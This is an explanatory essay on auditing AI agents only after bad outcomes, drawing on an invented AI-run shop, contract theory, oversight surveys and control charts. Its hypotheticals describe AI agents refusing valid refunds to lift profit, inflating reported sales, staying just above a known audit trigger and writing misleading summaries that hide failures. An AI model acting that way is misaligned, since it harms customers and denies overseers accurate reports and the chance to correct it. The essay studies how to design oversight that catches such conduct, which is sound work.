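# Auditing AI Agents Only After Bad Outcomes

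## What it means to audit an agent only after bad outcomes

An outcome-triggered audit is a close look at an agent's conduct that takes place only when a result falls below a set level, called the trigger. The practice occurs wherever one party delegates work to another. The party that delegates the task and owns the result is the principal, or owner. The agent carries out the task and may be an employee, a contractor, an advertising firm or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is software that plans and acts by itself over many steps. Owners seldom follow every step. They watch an outcome metric, such as weekly profit or sales per advertising dollar, and leave the agent alone until the metric falls below the trigger.

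An audit here examines what the agent did to produce the profit figure: which prices it charged, what it bought, and what it told customers. Rechecking the figure itself, however carefully, is not an audit. An audit is the way to find misconduct, meaning conduct that the law forbids or the owner would forbid, whatever its effect on profit.

### A shop with one number on the dashboard

Suppose the owner of an online shop uses an AI agent to set prices, buy advertising and answer refund requests. Each Monday, the owner sees only the previous week's profit, which is normally about $10,000. Nobody opens the agent's records unless profit falls below $8,000. After a week that earns $7,400, the owner reads through the price changes, advertising orders and refund correspondence to find out what went wrong.

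The figures are invented, but the shop has a real precedent. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let a Claude model, long since superseded, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent's task, according to the instructions reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was to "generate profits". It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and an owner watching the balance would have noticed the loss. But the researchers were also studying the agent's conduct, so they saw things the balance would not have shown. For example, the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

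A fall in profit is only one possible reason for an owner to audit an agent. In a continuous audit, the owner or someone acting for the owner checks every action as it happens, which in the shop would mean every new price and refund decision. A random audit leaves the timing or the target to chance. For example, the owner might read twenty randomly chosen refund conversations every week, whether the week was good or bad. A complaint-driven audit starts when someone outside reports a problem, such as a customer who cannot get a refund and writes directly to the owner. Complaints can reveal harms that cost the owner nothing, but they depend on the victim knowing about the harm and whom to tell, and a customer who has paid an inflated price often knows neither.

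Firms can combine these. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents to work and found some that used a second AI model to score each of the agent's responses. These teams sent low-scoring responses to human experts and had people check a random sample of the high-scoring ones, so they also audited work that looked fine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve each action in a long chain and lists several substitutes: approval at defined checkpoints, monitoring while the agent runs, review in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems. None of these has to wait for a bad result. The same document would let owners relax approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability, so the standard of evidence matters a great deal.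 If owners accept a run of profitable weeks as evidence, they are again judging the agent by its outcomes.

What the shop owner sees and fails to see fits in a table with four cells.

| | Proper conduct | Improper conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Good result** (profit of $8,000 or more) | No audit. The agent priced sensibly and treated customers fairly. | No audit. The agent turned down valid refund claims and the shop kept the money. |
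| **Bad result** (profit below $8,000) | Audit. A supplier raised its prices and the agent did nothing wrong. | Audit. The agent turned down valid refund claims and customers stopped buying. |

The owner audits the agent only after a week when profit falls, whether or not the agent misbehaved. When profit falls in a week without misconduct (the lower left cell), the owner spends an afternoon on the records and finds nothing amiss. Nobody checks the records if the agent misbehaves but profit holds up (the upper right cell). The agent's conduct is the same in both cells on the right. They differ only in whether enough customers reacted soon enough to reduce that week's profit.

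Misconduct can also prevent an audit by raising profit. Suppose that, through ordinary bad luck, the shop would have earned only $7,700 in a week. That would have triggered an audit, and the owner would have read the refund correspondence on Monday. But if refused refunds add $600, profit is $8,300 and the owner does not look.

Auditing only after bad outcomes also limits what an owner can learn from the audits that do take place. Suppose results fall low enough to trigger an audit in ten weeks of a year, and the audits find that the agent acted properly in all ten. The owner can't assume the same of the other forty-two weeks, because the owner chose the ten for their poor results. Changing the metric does not by itself solve this problem. Sales per advertising dollar, for instance, cannot show how many buyers would have come without the advertising. To estimate that, the owner needs a holdout,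 such as a region with no advertisements, to compare with the rest of the business.

None of this makes the practice foolish. Audits cost time and money, and economic theory supports waiting for poor results under certain conditions.

### Taylor's exception principle, and the half that went missing

Managers worked this way long before there was software to supervise. The classic statement comes from Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) describes the head of a big firm "fairly swamped" by paperwork, who feels he must initial every sheet and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor preferred the opposite policy, which he called the "exception principle". The manager should receive only condensed reports that compare current figures with past averages or standards, and an assistant should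 first go over these and point out "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". The manager would then need only a few minutes to read them, leaving him time to consider broader policy and study "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

The shop owner's Monday routine descends from Taylor's method but omits parts of it. Taylor wanted summaries that covered all of the elements that enter into management, while the shop owner has a single number. Taylor also wanted the summaries to report both unusually good and unusually poor results. In today's terms, a lower-tailed audit looks into unusually poor results and an upper-tailed audit looks into unusually good ones. The usual outcome-triggered audit is only lower-tailed. Taylor's stated reason for reporting the good exceptions was to give the manager a full view of progress, not to detect fraud. Still, a manager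 who followed his advice would at least have seen the suspiciously good week.

Taylor also distrusted profit as a signal. In the opening pages of the same book, he reports that in many, if not most, companies he saw no apparent relation between good shop management and success. A badly run works could succeed because of its location, financial strength, patents or good sales department, and where every competitor was equally backward, bad management did not reduce dividends. Taylor concluded that the earning of dividends is "but a poor guide" to the quality of shop management. He was writing about inefficiency, not misconduct, but the same reasoning applies to agents, because an agent's conduct is only one of many causes of profit.

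The broader name for Taylor's idea is management by exception, in which a manager acts only when results depart from plan. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 article by Dekker and Woods based on an experiment with air traffic controllers, traces how the idea spread from offices to machines. In the mid-1970s, engineers who studied how people supervise automated systems adopted the principle, with the computer in place of Taylor's assistant. By 1988 one of those engineers, Wiener, had left the good exceptions out of the principle, saying that managers should be left alone "as long as things are going well or according to plan".

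Dekker and Woods call it an anomaly when a supervised process departs from what people expect of it, and reserve "exception" for a judgment about how well somebody else is handling the situation. For the shop owner, a drop in weekly profit to $7,400 is an anomaly. The judgment that the agent is cheating customers is an exception, and it can be true in a week with no anomaly. Dekker and Woods complain that the literature on supervision blurred the two, and an owner who treats a drop in profit as the sign of misconduct makes the same mistake.

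The engineers also left a scale on which to place the practice. Thomas Sheridan set out ten levels of supervisory control, running from full human control to full automation. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the machine only proposes, first with a complete set of options, then with a short list, then with a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 on it acts without asking, and the levels differ in what the human hears afterwards:

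- at level 7 the machine always reports what it did;
- at level 8 it reports only if the human asks;
- at level 9 it reports only if it decides to;
- at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

Outcome-triggered auditing is closest to level 8 on Sheridan's list. The agent changes a price or refuses a refund on its own, and the owner sees the record only after asking for it. The fit is imperfect because the owner receives the profit figure every week without asking, and has to request only the report on conduct. Sheridan's list also has no rule for when a supervisor should ask, as Dekker and Woods point out. Outcome-triggered auditing adds one, which is that the owner asks when profit is low.

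An owner at level 8 can slip to level 9 without noticing. If the only record of the refund conversations is a summary the agent wrote, the agent has in effect decided what to report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. To audit the agent, the owner needs records it did not write, such as the messages themselves and the bank's list of payments.

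### How closely people supervise AI agents in 2026

Nobody seems to have measured how many owners audit their AI agents only after bad outcomes. But there is good evidence on how often people check an agent's actions before or during the work, and the best of it comes from records of what users did rather than from polls.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code required the user to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).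 Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something needs correction.

Programmers who interrupt Claude Code are also managing by exception, but they are often watching the work itself, while the shop owner sees only the result. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, which makes their agents easier to supervise than most.

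There is less evidence about agents outside programming. Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending a message, that other companies' agents made through its developer interface. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none, though it could also miss reviews that took place in a customer's own systems. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent, so the data include few agents like the shop's. One small cluster of agents was similar, trading cryptocurrency for profit with very little human direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the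 trades were real.

By August, Anthropic had evidence that user approval is a weaker check than it looks. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests and began a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself, but a controlled test is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check that reviews each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working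 on their own code, and Anthropic had a product to promote, but the gap is very large.

Since August 14, that check has replaced human approval by default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans. Software now performs a continuous audit that people were performing badly, but it looks only for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It might well stop a shop's agent from wiping the customer database, but it was not built to detect a polite refusal of a valid refund.

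The most useful figures for firms in general come from ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, which polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Only 36% said that humans approve most AI actions before they take effect. Another 26% said that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said that humans intervene only when something alerts them to a potential problem. One in five did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. The 11% is the closest figure in these sources to a count of outcome-triggered auditing. It may be too high, because an alert can come from a security scanner or an angry customer as easily as from a fall in profit, or too low, because some of those who review selected decisions may select them because the results were poor.

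Other surveys disagree about where firms are heading. Pan and colleagues, whose data run from April to November 2025, found that 68% of the agents in their survey took at most ten steps before a human stepped in. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a poll, taken a year later, of 3,600 managers at large companies. More than half said that their AI systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. But Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of firms that let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month probably reflects the polling as much as any change in the firms. The three surveys also used different questions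 and respondents, so they do not establish a trend.

Two smaller studies come closer to what the shop owner does. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use for everyday tasks. Users who discussed reviewing the agent preferred to check it before or after a run, and they judged success by the outcome, such as a sales approach that ended in a deal. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on tasks where some of the defects were silent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others. A visible failure could prompt them to look more closely, though the effect did not always last.

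## When waiting for poor results is the right policy

An owner who checks the shop's records only after a bad week may be making good use of scarce time. If reading them takes an afternoon, checking every week takes 52 afternoons a year, and most of those checks find nothing. Since the 1970s, economists have studied which results justify a closer look. They often conclude that the worst ones do, but their reasons differ from model to model, and some don't apply when the agent is software.

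### The lender who inspects only on default

Ordinary debt works much like an outcome-triggered audit. A lender advances $10,000 to a small business in return for $11,000 a year later, and examines the business's books only if it defaults. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, explained such simple contracts by assuming that only the borrower knows how well the business did, unless someone pays to find out. Economists call this setting costly state verification. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) traces it to Townsend and to Gale and Hellwig (1985), who applied it to debt.

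The borrower must owe the same $11,000 after every report that the lender does not check, because otherwise the borrower would always report whichever result required the smallest payment. A borrower who offers less has to face an inspection, or every borrower would claim to be unable to pay. Since each inspection wastes money, the lender should take everything the business has in a default. The fixed payment can then be lower, which makes defaults and inspections rarer.

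The lender inspects low results because a dishonest borrower would report a low result. An agent who gains by looking successful would report a high one, so the same reasoning favours inspecting high results. The lender's inspection also differs from an audit of conduct because it establishes how much the business earned, which the borrower already knows.

### Dye's theorem

In *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, Dye (1986) models an owner who sees an agent's output but not the agent's actions, and who can then pay for more information about those actions. The owner may audit at random, but Dye proves that in a variety of contexts the best policy is a fixed, lower-tailed rule, under which the owner investigates only if output falls below a critical level.

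Setty (2015), in *Moral Hazard and Endogenous Monitoring*, uses a simpler model that makes the reason easier to see. Suppose a human manager runs the shop. A manager who works hard has a good month 60% of the time, and one who slacks never does. Working hard lowers the manager's wellbeing by 12 units. If the owner watches only results, the bonus for a good month must be worth at least 20 units, because a 60% chance of 20 is worth 12.

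Now suppose the owner audits after every bad month, and the audit finds proof of hard work half the time if the manager worked hard. A hard-working manager then earns the bonus 80% of the time, so a bonus worth 15 units is enough. The manager's pay is less risky, and since people want extra pay for bearing risk, the owner's wage bill falls. Auditing a good month would be a waste, because only a manager who worked hard could have had one. These audits mainly clear managers who worked hard but had bad luck.

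Dye's theorem does not need a good result to prove good conduct, only that better results are stronger evidence of it. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. To test for it, divide the probability of each result under proper conduct by its probability under misconduct. The property holds if this ratio never falls as results improve. Here are some invented figures for the shop:

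| Weekly profit | Proper conduct | Careless buying | Refusing valid refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $8,000 | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| $8,000 to $12,000 | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Above $12,000 | 20% | 5% | 40% |

For careless buying, the ratio rises from 0.33 for profits below $8,000 to 1.7 and then 4 at higher profits, so the property holds. For refused refunds, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2 to 0.5, so a very profitable week is evidence against the agent and Dye's theorem does not apply.

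Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, extend Dye's model to purchases of AI work and name four of its assumptions:

- Better results are stronger evidence of good conduct.
- Once the agent's conduct is given, the audit's findings are independent of the result. An audit that relies on the same faulty sales ledger as the profit figure fails this test.
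- The agent strictly dislikes risk.
- Inspection costs move in one direction as quality changes.

Saig and colleagues consider the first two natural, but think the other two make less sense for AI.

*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* (Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné, 2002) shows that the assumption about risk matters more than it may seem. In their model, an audit adds a gamble to the agent's pay, because the findings might help or hurt the agent. The owner has to compensate the agent for that gamble, and so wants to audit when the compensation is cheapest. For an agent with logarithmic utility, a common assumption, the compensation for a given gamble rises in proportion to the wage. Wages are lower after poor results, so that is when the owner should audit.

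The answer can reverse if the agent has a different attitude to risk. The inverse of the agent's utility function, φ, gives the wage φ(v) that provides satisfaction v. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné prove that the best audits are lower-tailed if the third derivative of φ is positive and upper-tailed if it is negative. If it is zero, only the number of audits matters. For an agent with constant relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike for proportional gambles, the third derivative changes sign at a coefficient of one-half. Economists usually assume a higher coefficient for people, which favours lower-tailed audits.

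In these models, the owner designs pay and audits so that the agent chooses to behave well, and a bad result is then bad luck. The audits don't need to catch many cheats, because they work by shaping what the agent expects.

An owner can audit some results more thoroughly than others. In *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, Kim and Suh (1992) let the owner decide how much to spend on each investigation and found that, under certain conditions, the best amount falls steadily as the result improves. In the shop, the owner might skim the records after a week at $7,800 and spend a full day on them after a week at $4,000. Companies seem to do roughly this. *Disappointment Aversion, Corporate Standards, and Variance Analysis*, a conference paper, treats investigating only poor results as common practice, but attributes it to the agent's disappointment at missing a target.

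### Where an audit finds the most misconduct

An owner who only wants to find misconduct can ignore wages and use Bayes' rule. Suppose misconduct occurs in 10% of weeks, proper conduct leads to a bad week 20% of the time, and an audit always detects misconduct. A bad week's usefulness as a warning then depends on how often misconduct leads to one. The table uses the rates given above for careless buying (60%) and refused refunds (10%).

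| In 1,000 weeks | Misconduct ends badly 60% of the time | Misconduct ends badly 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weeks | 240 | 190 |
| Bad weeks with misconduct | 60 (25%) | 10 (about 5%) |
| Good weeks | 760 | 810 |
| Good weeks with misconduct | 40 (about 5%) | 90 (about 11%) |

The owner should wait for bad weeks when the misconduct is careless buying. Auditing all 240 bad weeks finds 60 cases, while auditing 240 weeks chosen at random from the whole period would find only 24. For refused refunds, auditing the 190 bad weeks finds ten cases, while the same number of audits would find about 19 in weeks chosen at random and about 21 in good weeks alone. Waiting finds more cases than random auditing only if misconduct ends badly more than 20% of the time, which is how often proper conduct ends badly. At exactly 20%, the owner can't learn anything about conduct from profit.

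If an audit costs $150 and catching misconduct saves $1,000, an audit pays only when the chance of misconduct exceeds 15%. When the misconduct is careless buying, the chance is high enough after a bad week to justify an audit. When the misconduct is refusing refunds, the chance is too low after both good and bad weeks, so a cost-conscious owner audits nothing, even though the agent misbehaves one week in ten. If the cost of an audit falls to $100, the threshold drops to 10%, and good weeks become worth auditing while bad weeks do not.

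The owner has to know which case applies, and can't find out by auditing only bad weeks. Suppose those audits find misconduct about 5% of the time. That result is equally consistent with an agent that refuses refunds in 10% of all weeks and one that buys carelessly in fewer than 2%. To tell them apart, the owner has to audit some good weeks too.

### When good results deserve the closer look

Economists knew early on that auditing only after poor results is not always best. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) describes Baiman and Demski (1980) as studying an owner who can pay an external auditor for a further signal. According to Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné, Baiman and Demski identified a wide range of situations in which the best audits are either lower-tailed (after poor results) or upper-tailed (after good results). When upper-tailed audits are best,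 the agent welcomes them because they raise the agent's expected satisfaction.

Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, applied this to an agent with two tasks, one harder to assess than the other. Strong rewards for the task that is easier to assess usually lead the agent to neglect the other. Under the proposed scheme, someone assesses the harder-to-assess task only when the other goes well, and pay depends on both. For the shop, this would mean reading the refund correspondence after the most profitable weeks and paying a bonus if customers had been treated fairly. A human manager would want to make high profits to earn the assessment and to treat customers well to pass it. The scheme works only if the agent's aversion to risk falls quickly enough as wealth rises.

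An owner also has reason to inspect good results when the agent can inflate the metric. The profit figure is then partly the agent's own claim, and the owner has the lender's problem, except that the agent gains by overstating results rather than understating them. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who might make false claims to obtain benefits or credit. In their model, the owner sets the chance of an audit for each possible claim so that no one gains by lying. Suppose a contractor earns $200 for reporting a good week and $100 for a bad one, and loses $400 if an audit exposes a false report. To make lying lose money on average, the owner must audit more than a quarter of the good reports and none of the bad ones. Das and colleagues also found that, under their assumptions, adjusting the audit rates to the overall mix of reports is no better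 than fixing them in advance.

Sometimes the agent inflates the value of a proposal instead of a past result. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that knows the value of many options, such as suppliers, and may exaggerate the value of the one it recommends. When asking the agent costs nothing, the owner can secure at least a third of the best achievable value by either inspecting one option the agent proposes or searching without the agent, whichever policy is better in that case. An owner who always uses the same policy can do far worse.

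Saig and colleagues tested such ideas on AI work. In their model, a company pays a provider for a strong model, but the provider may secretly use a cheaper one. The company gets a rough, free measure of quality and can pay for a better one before deciding what to pay the provider. One experiment used six OpenAI models and 500 software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The company ran two tests on the provider's work and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to test further after the work passed both initial tests. As tests became more expensive, the best policy switched to testing further after the work failed both, and eventually to no further testing. This is probably because strong models pass more often than they fail, so testing further after passes means paying for more tests.

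In their test on general questions, the free measure was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the costly one was a comparison with another model's answer. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 for those that won the comparison and $0.03 for any long answer. This left the customer 14% better off than the best contract without selective inspection. One of the cheaper models tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one, so length did not measure quality here, and the customer had to know about this tendency to use length as a trigger for inspection.

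Some conditions call for two-tailed audits, which look into both unusually bad and unusually good results. According to Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné, Young (1986) showed this in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* for agents whose attitudes to risk fit neither the lower-tailed nor the upper-tailed case, and Lambert (1985) showed it for results and audit findings that are correlated. The shop may well meet Lambert's condition, since a surge in orders could raise profit and also fill the records with late deliveries.

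Random audits become attractive when the agent can choose what the owner sees, because such an agent can learn where a fixed audit trigger lies and stay just above it. Mookherjee and Png (1989) reconsidered costly state verification and showed that the owner does better to inspect at random than to inspect every suspicious report. If a one-in-four chance of inspection is enough to deter lying, certain inspection wastes three-quarters of the cost. This result is consistent with Dye's, because Dye's agent influences output through effort but cannot choose the figure the owner sees.

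The best random policy may still depend on history. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies firms that want a reputation for quality, and finds that an inspector can do best by keeping a list of recently inspected firms and inspecting a random selection of the rest.

### An owner who expects good conduct

All these policies assume that the owner will carry them out, but an owner may have good reason not to. Suppose the threat of an audit after every bad week cuts a human manager's misconduct from 10% of weeks to 2%. If misconduct ends badly 60% of the time, the chance of finding it after a bad week is then about 6%. An audit saves $58 on average but costs $150, so an owner who decides week by week will skip it. With these figures, auditing after a bad week stops being worthwhile once misconduct falls below about 5.6% of all weeks. If the manager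 realizes that the owner will skip the audits, the misconduct will return.

Economists call this a commitment problem, because the owner would gain by making a promise that later becomes costly to keep. It has a further, surprising consequence, which Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, bring out in a game between an AI "solver" that may misbehave and an AI "auditor" that may check its work. If the solver always behaved, the auditor would stop checking; if the auditor never checked, the solver would misbehave. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with some misconduct and some audits:

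- share of proper conduct = (value of a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm)
- share of work audited = gain from misconduct ÷ (reward for passing − reward for failing an audit)

With the shop's earlier figures of $1,000 for a catch, $150 for an audit and no cost for false alarms, proper conduct settles at 85%. If the agent gains $100 from misconduct and loses $400 when an audit exposes it, the owner audits a quarter of the work. Doubling the penalty to $800 halves the audits to 12.5%, but misconduct stays at 15% because the formula for conduct does not include the penalty. Lowering the cost of an audit to $50 does reduce misconduct, to 5%. Agarwal and colleagues add that the two sides need not settle at these levels, so they adjust the rewards continually during training.

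Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* about misconduct that nobody can observe directly, such as doping in sport. They found that harsher punishment can even weaken deterrence, because it reduces how much monitoring an enforcer can credibly do.

An owner can avoid the problem by making audits hard to cancel, for example by prepaying an outside auditor. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* describes a more unusual solution from Jost (1991), in which the owner must either inspect the agent or pay the agent what the inspection would have cost, so skipping the inspection saves nothing.

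Commitment can also make random audits look better than they are. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) points out that an owner could inspect with a tiny probability and promise an enormous payment if the inspection finds good work. For example, to motivate work that costs the agent $10, the owner could inspect one job in a thousand and pay $10,000 if the agent had done the work. The average payment is still $10, and the inspections cost almost nothing. No real agent would accept such terms, so the paper allows inspection only to reduce a payment promised in advance. Saig and colleagues rule out such unrealistic contracts either with the same restriction or by removing the owner's power to commit to an inspection rate. Under either restriction, random inspection still saves money in some cases.

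### An agent that earns no wage

Dye's manager responds to audits because they affect pay, but the shop's AI agent earns no pay and has no savings to lose. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, because such an agent could pay the owner a fixed rent and keep the profit, which would give it every reason to run the business well. An AI agent cannot pay rent, and rent would not protect customers anyway, because refusing their refunds would still be profitable. The argument from pay and risk therefore does not apply to the software, but the Bayesian argument still does because it concerns only where misconduct is likely to be. An owner who finds misconduct can change the agent's instructions, replace the agent or, with access to the model, retrain it.

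*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) cites a study by Dee and Wyckoff (2015) in which a credible threat of dismissal led more low-performing teachers to leave and improved the later performance of those who stayed. An owner can likewise remove a poor performer by switching to a different AI agent. The improvement among those who stay is harder to count on, because it depends on workers knowing about the threat and wanting to keep their jobs. Whether an AI agent acts as if it wants to avoid replacement depends on its training and instructions.

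If the owner audits only bad weeks, replacing the agents caught also selects for misconduct that rarely hurts profit, even if no agent plans to avoid the audits. Suppose a company has many shops, each run by its own agent. Some agents buy carelessly and others refuse valid refunds, each in five weeks of the year. The company replaces every agent that an audit catches. With the chances of a bad week used above, about 1% of the careless buyers last the year uncaught, compared with 59% of the agents that refuse refunds, because refusing refunds hurts profit less often.

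Retraining can deter misconduct in a limited sense. Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to behave in some way only if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write code or decline, while a second model tried to find a test that the code would fail. A controller kept changing the rewards for both. The share of tasks on which the first model submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed near 60%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the model trained with changing rewards submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but it declined more often and solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run.

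In that experiment, the researchers ran every submitted program against a set of correct tests, so training could penalise wrong code whether or not it looked successful. The shop owner lacks that advantage. An owner who retrains an agent using only the audits of bad weeks would penalise careless buying far more often than refused refunds. If the same training also rewarded profit, it could make refused refunds more common.

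Instructions are easier to change, but the owner should be careful about what the instructions mention. If the owner tells the agent that any week below $8,000 will trigger an audit, the agent has a figure to stay above. An instruction to honour valid refund claims at least addresses the conduct the owner cares about, although only an audit can show whether the agent follows it.

Dye's reasoning applies more directly to the company that provides the agent, which earns fees and can lose them. Saig and colleagues designed their contracts for such a provider. They assume the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms, and they warn that a provider may learn to game a crude measure, for instance by tuning its model to write longer answers if the contract rewards length. Similarly, a provider that earned a share of the shop's profit would gain whenever its agent refused a valid refund.

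## Which harms a profit trigger can register

A profit trigger has to distinguish the effect of misconduct from ordinary changes in profit. How long the agent can do harm before the trigger fires depends mainly on how the harm affects profit.

### Five classes of harm

Each of these could happen in the online shop:

- **Harms that cut profit now.** The agent pays a supplier too much for stock.
- **Harms that cut profit later.** The agent answers questions about past orders rudely. Those customers have already paid, so profit holds up until they fail to come back.
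- **Harms that fall on other people.** The agent leaves a list of customers' home addresses where anyone online can open it. The customers bear the risk and the shop earns as much as before.
- **Harms that raise profit.** The agent refuses valid refunds. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high belong here too.
- **Harms that corrupt the metric.** The agent leaves cancelled orders in the sales ledger, so the owner sees more profit than the shop made. Advertising fraud often works this way.

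The classes describe how a harm affects profit over a certain period, which has little to do with how serious the harm is. The leaked addresses may matter far more than the overpriced stock. A harm can also change class when the period is longer. Refused refunds raise profit this month but may cut it next year, and the leaked addresses cost the shop nothing until a regulator fines it.

### How long the alarm takes

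Suppose the shop has grown tenfold. Its weekly profit now averages $100,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the owner audits after any week with profit below $80,000. Suppose also that weekly profits are normally distributed and independent. Real profits vary by season and have runs of bad weeks, so the results below are only a guide.

The trigger is two standard deviations below the average, and a normal variable falls that low about 2.3% of the time. If an event has the same chance every week, the average wait for it is one divided by that chance, so the alarm sounds about once every 44 weeks even when there is no harm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, calculates delays the same way.

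If the agent starts to overpay for stock by $5,000 a week, average profit drops to $95,000, the weekly chance of an alarm rises to 6.7%, and the average wait for an alarm falls to about 15 weeks. By then the shop has lost about $75,000. About one time in six, the overpaying continues for more than half a year before the alarm sounds.

The leaked addresses don't change profit, so the wait for an alarm is 44 weeks, the same as with no harm. Any alarm is a coincidence, and the owner would do just as well by auditing one week in 44 at random.

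If refused refunds add $10,000 a week to profit, the trigger is three standard deviations below the new average, and the average wait for an audit is about 741 weeks, or more than 14 years. The agent's misbehavior has made an audit about 17 times less likely in any given week.

Suppose the rude replies drive customers away, but the shop only starts losing $5,000 a week after 26 weeks. Unless a chance alarm comes earlier, the wait for an alarm averages 41 weeks, 26 before the loss begins and 15 after. An owner who then reads only the bad week's records may find nothing wrong, because the replies that drove the customers away are months old.

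With the cancelled orders, the wait for an alarm depends on how much false profit the agent adds. If the agent overpays by $5,000 a week and overstates sales by the same amount, reported profit still averages $100,000 and the wait goes back to 44 weeks. If it adds enough to bring reported profit up to $80,000 whenever it falls short, the alarm never sounds.

The owner can move the trigger, at a price. The table gives the average number of weeks before an alarm.

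| Trigger | No harm | Overpaying costs $5,000 a week | Refused refunds add $10,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 6 | 3 | 44 |
| $85,000 | 15 | 6 | 161 |
| $80,000 | 44 | 15 | 741 |
| $75,000 | 161 | 44 | about 4,300 |

With a trigger of $90,000, the owner learns of the overpaying in about three weeks but gets about eight false alarms a year. Lowering the trigger to $75,000 cuts false alarms to about one every three years, but the shop then loses about $220,000 to overpaying before the alarm sounds. No trigger solves the problem of refused refunds. Even at $90,000, the alarm sounds about one-seventh as often when the agent refuses refunds as when it behaves properly.

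### Adding up small losses

An owner who looks at each week separately wastes information. Five weeks in a row at $88,000 are very unlikely to be bad luck, yet none of them would set off a trigger at $80,000. Similarly, an agent can keep every payment under a cap while the total exceeds it. Quality engineers call a trigger based on a single measurement a Shewhart chart. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the chart's weakness as "information loss", because it ignores past observations.

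The usual remedy is a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of shortfalls. To catch a loss of $5,000 a week, the shop owner could update the total every Monday:

new total = old total + ($100,000 − last week's profit) − $2,500, or zero if that is negative

The $2,500 allowance is half the loss the owner wants to catch. In normal times, it lowers the total by an average of $2,500 a week. When the agent overpays by $5,000 a week, the total rises by an average of $2,500 a week instead. Because the total can't go below zero, extra profit in a good spring can't offset losses in a bad summer. If the owner audits when the total passes about $31,500, false alarms occur about once in 44 weeks, as before.

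Suppose that profit over five weeks is $93,000, $88,000, $97,000, $91,000 and $86,000. The total starts at zero and rises to $4,500, $14,000, $14,500, $21,000 and $32,500, and the owner audits after the fifth week. The $80,000 trigger would not have fired in any of the five weeks.

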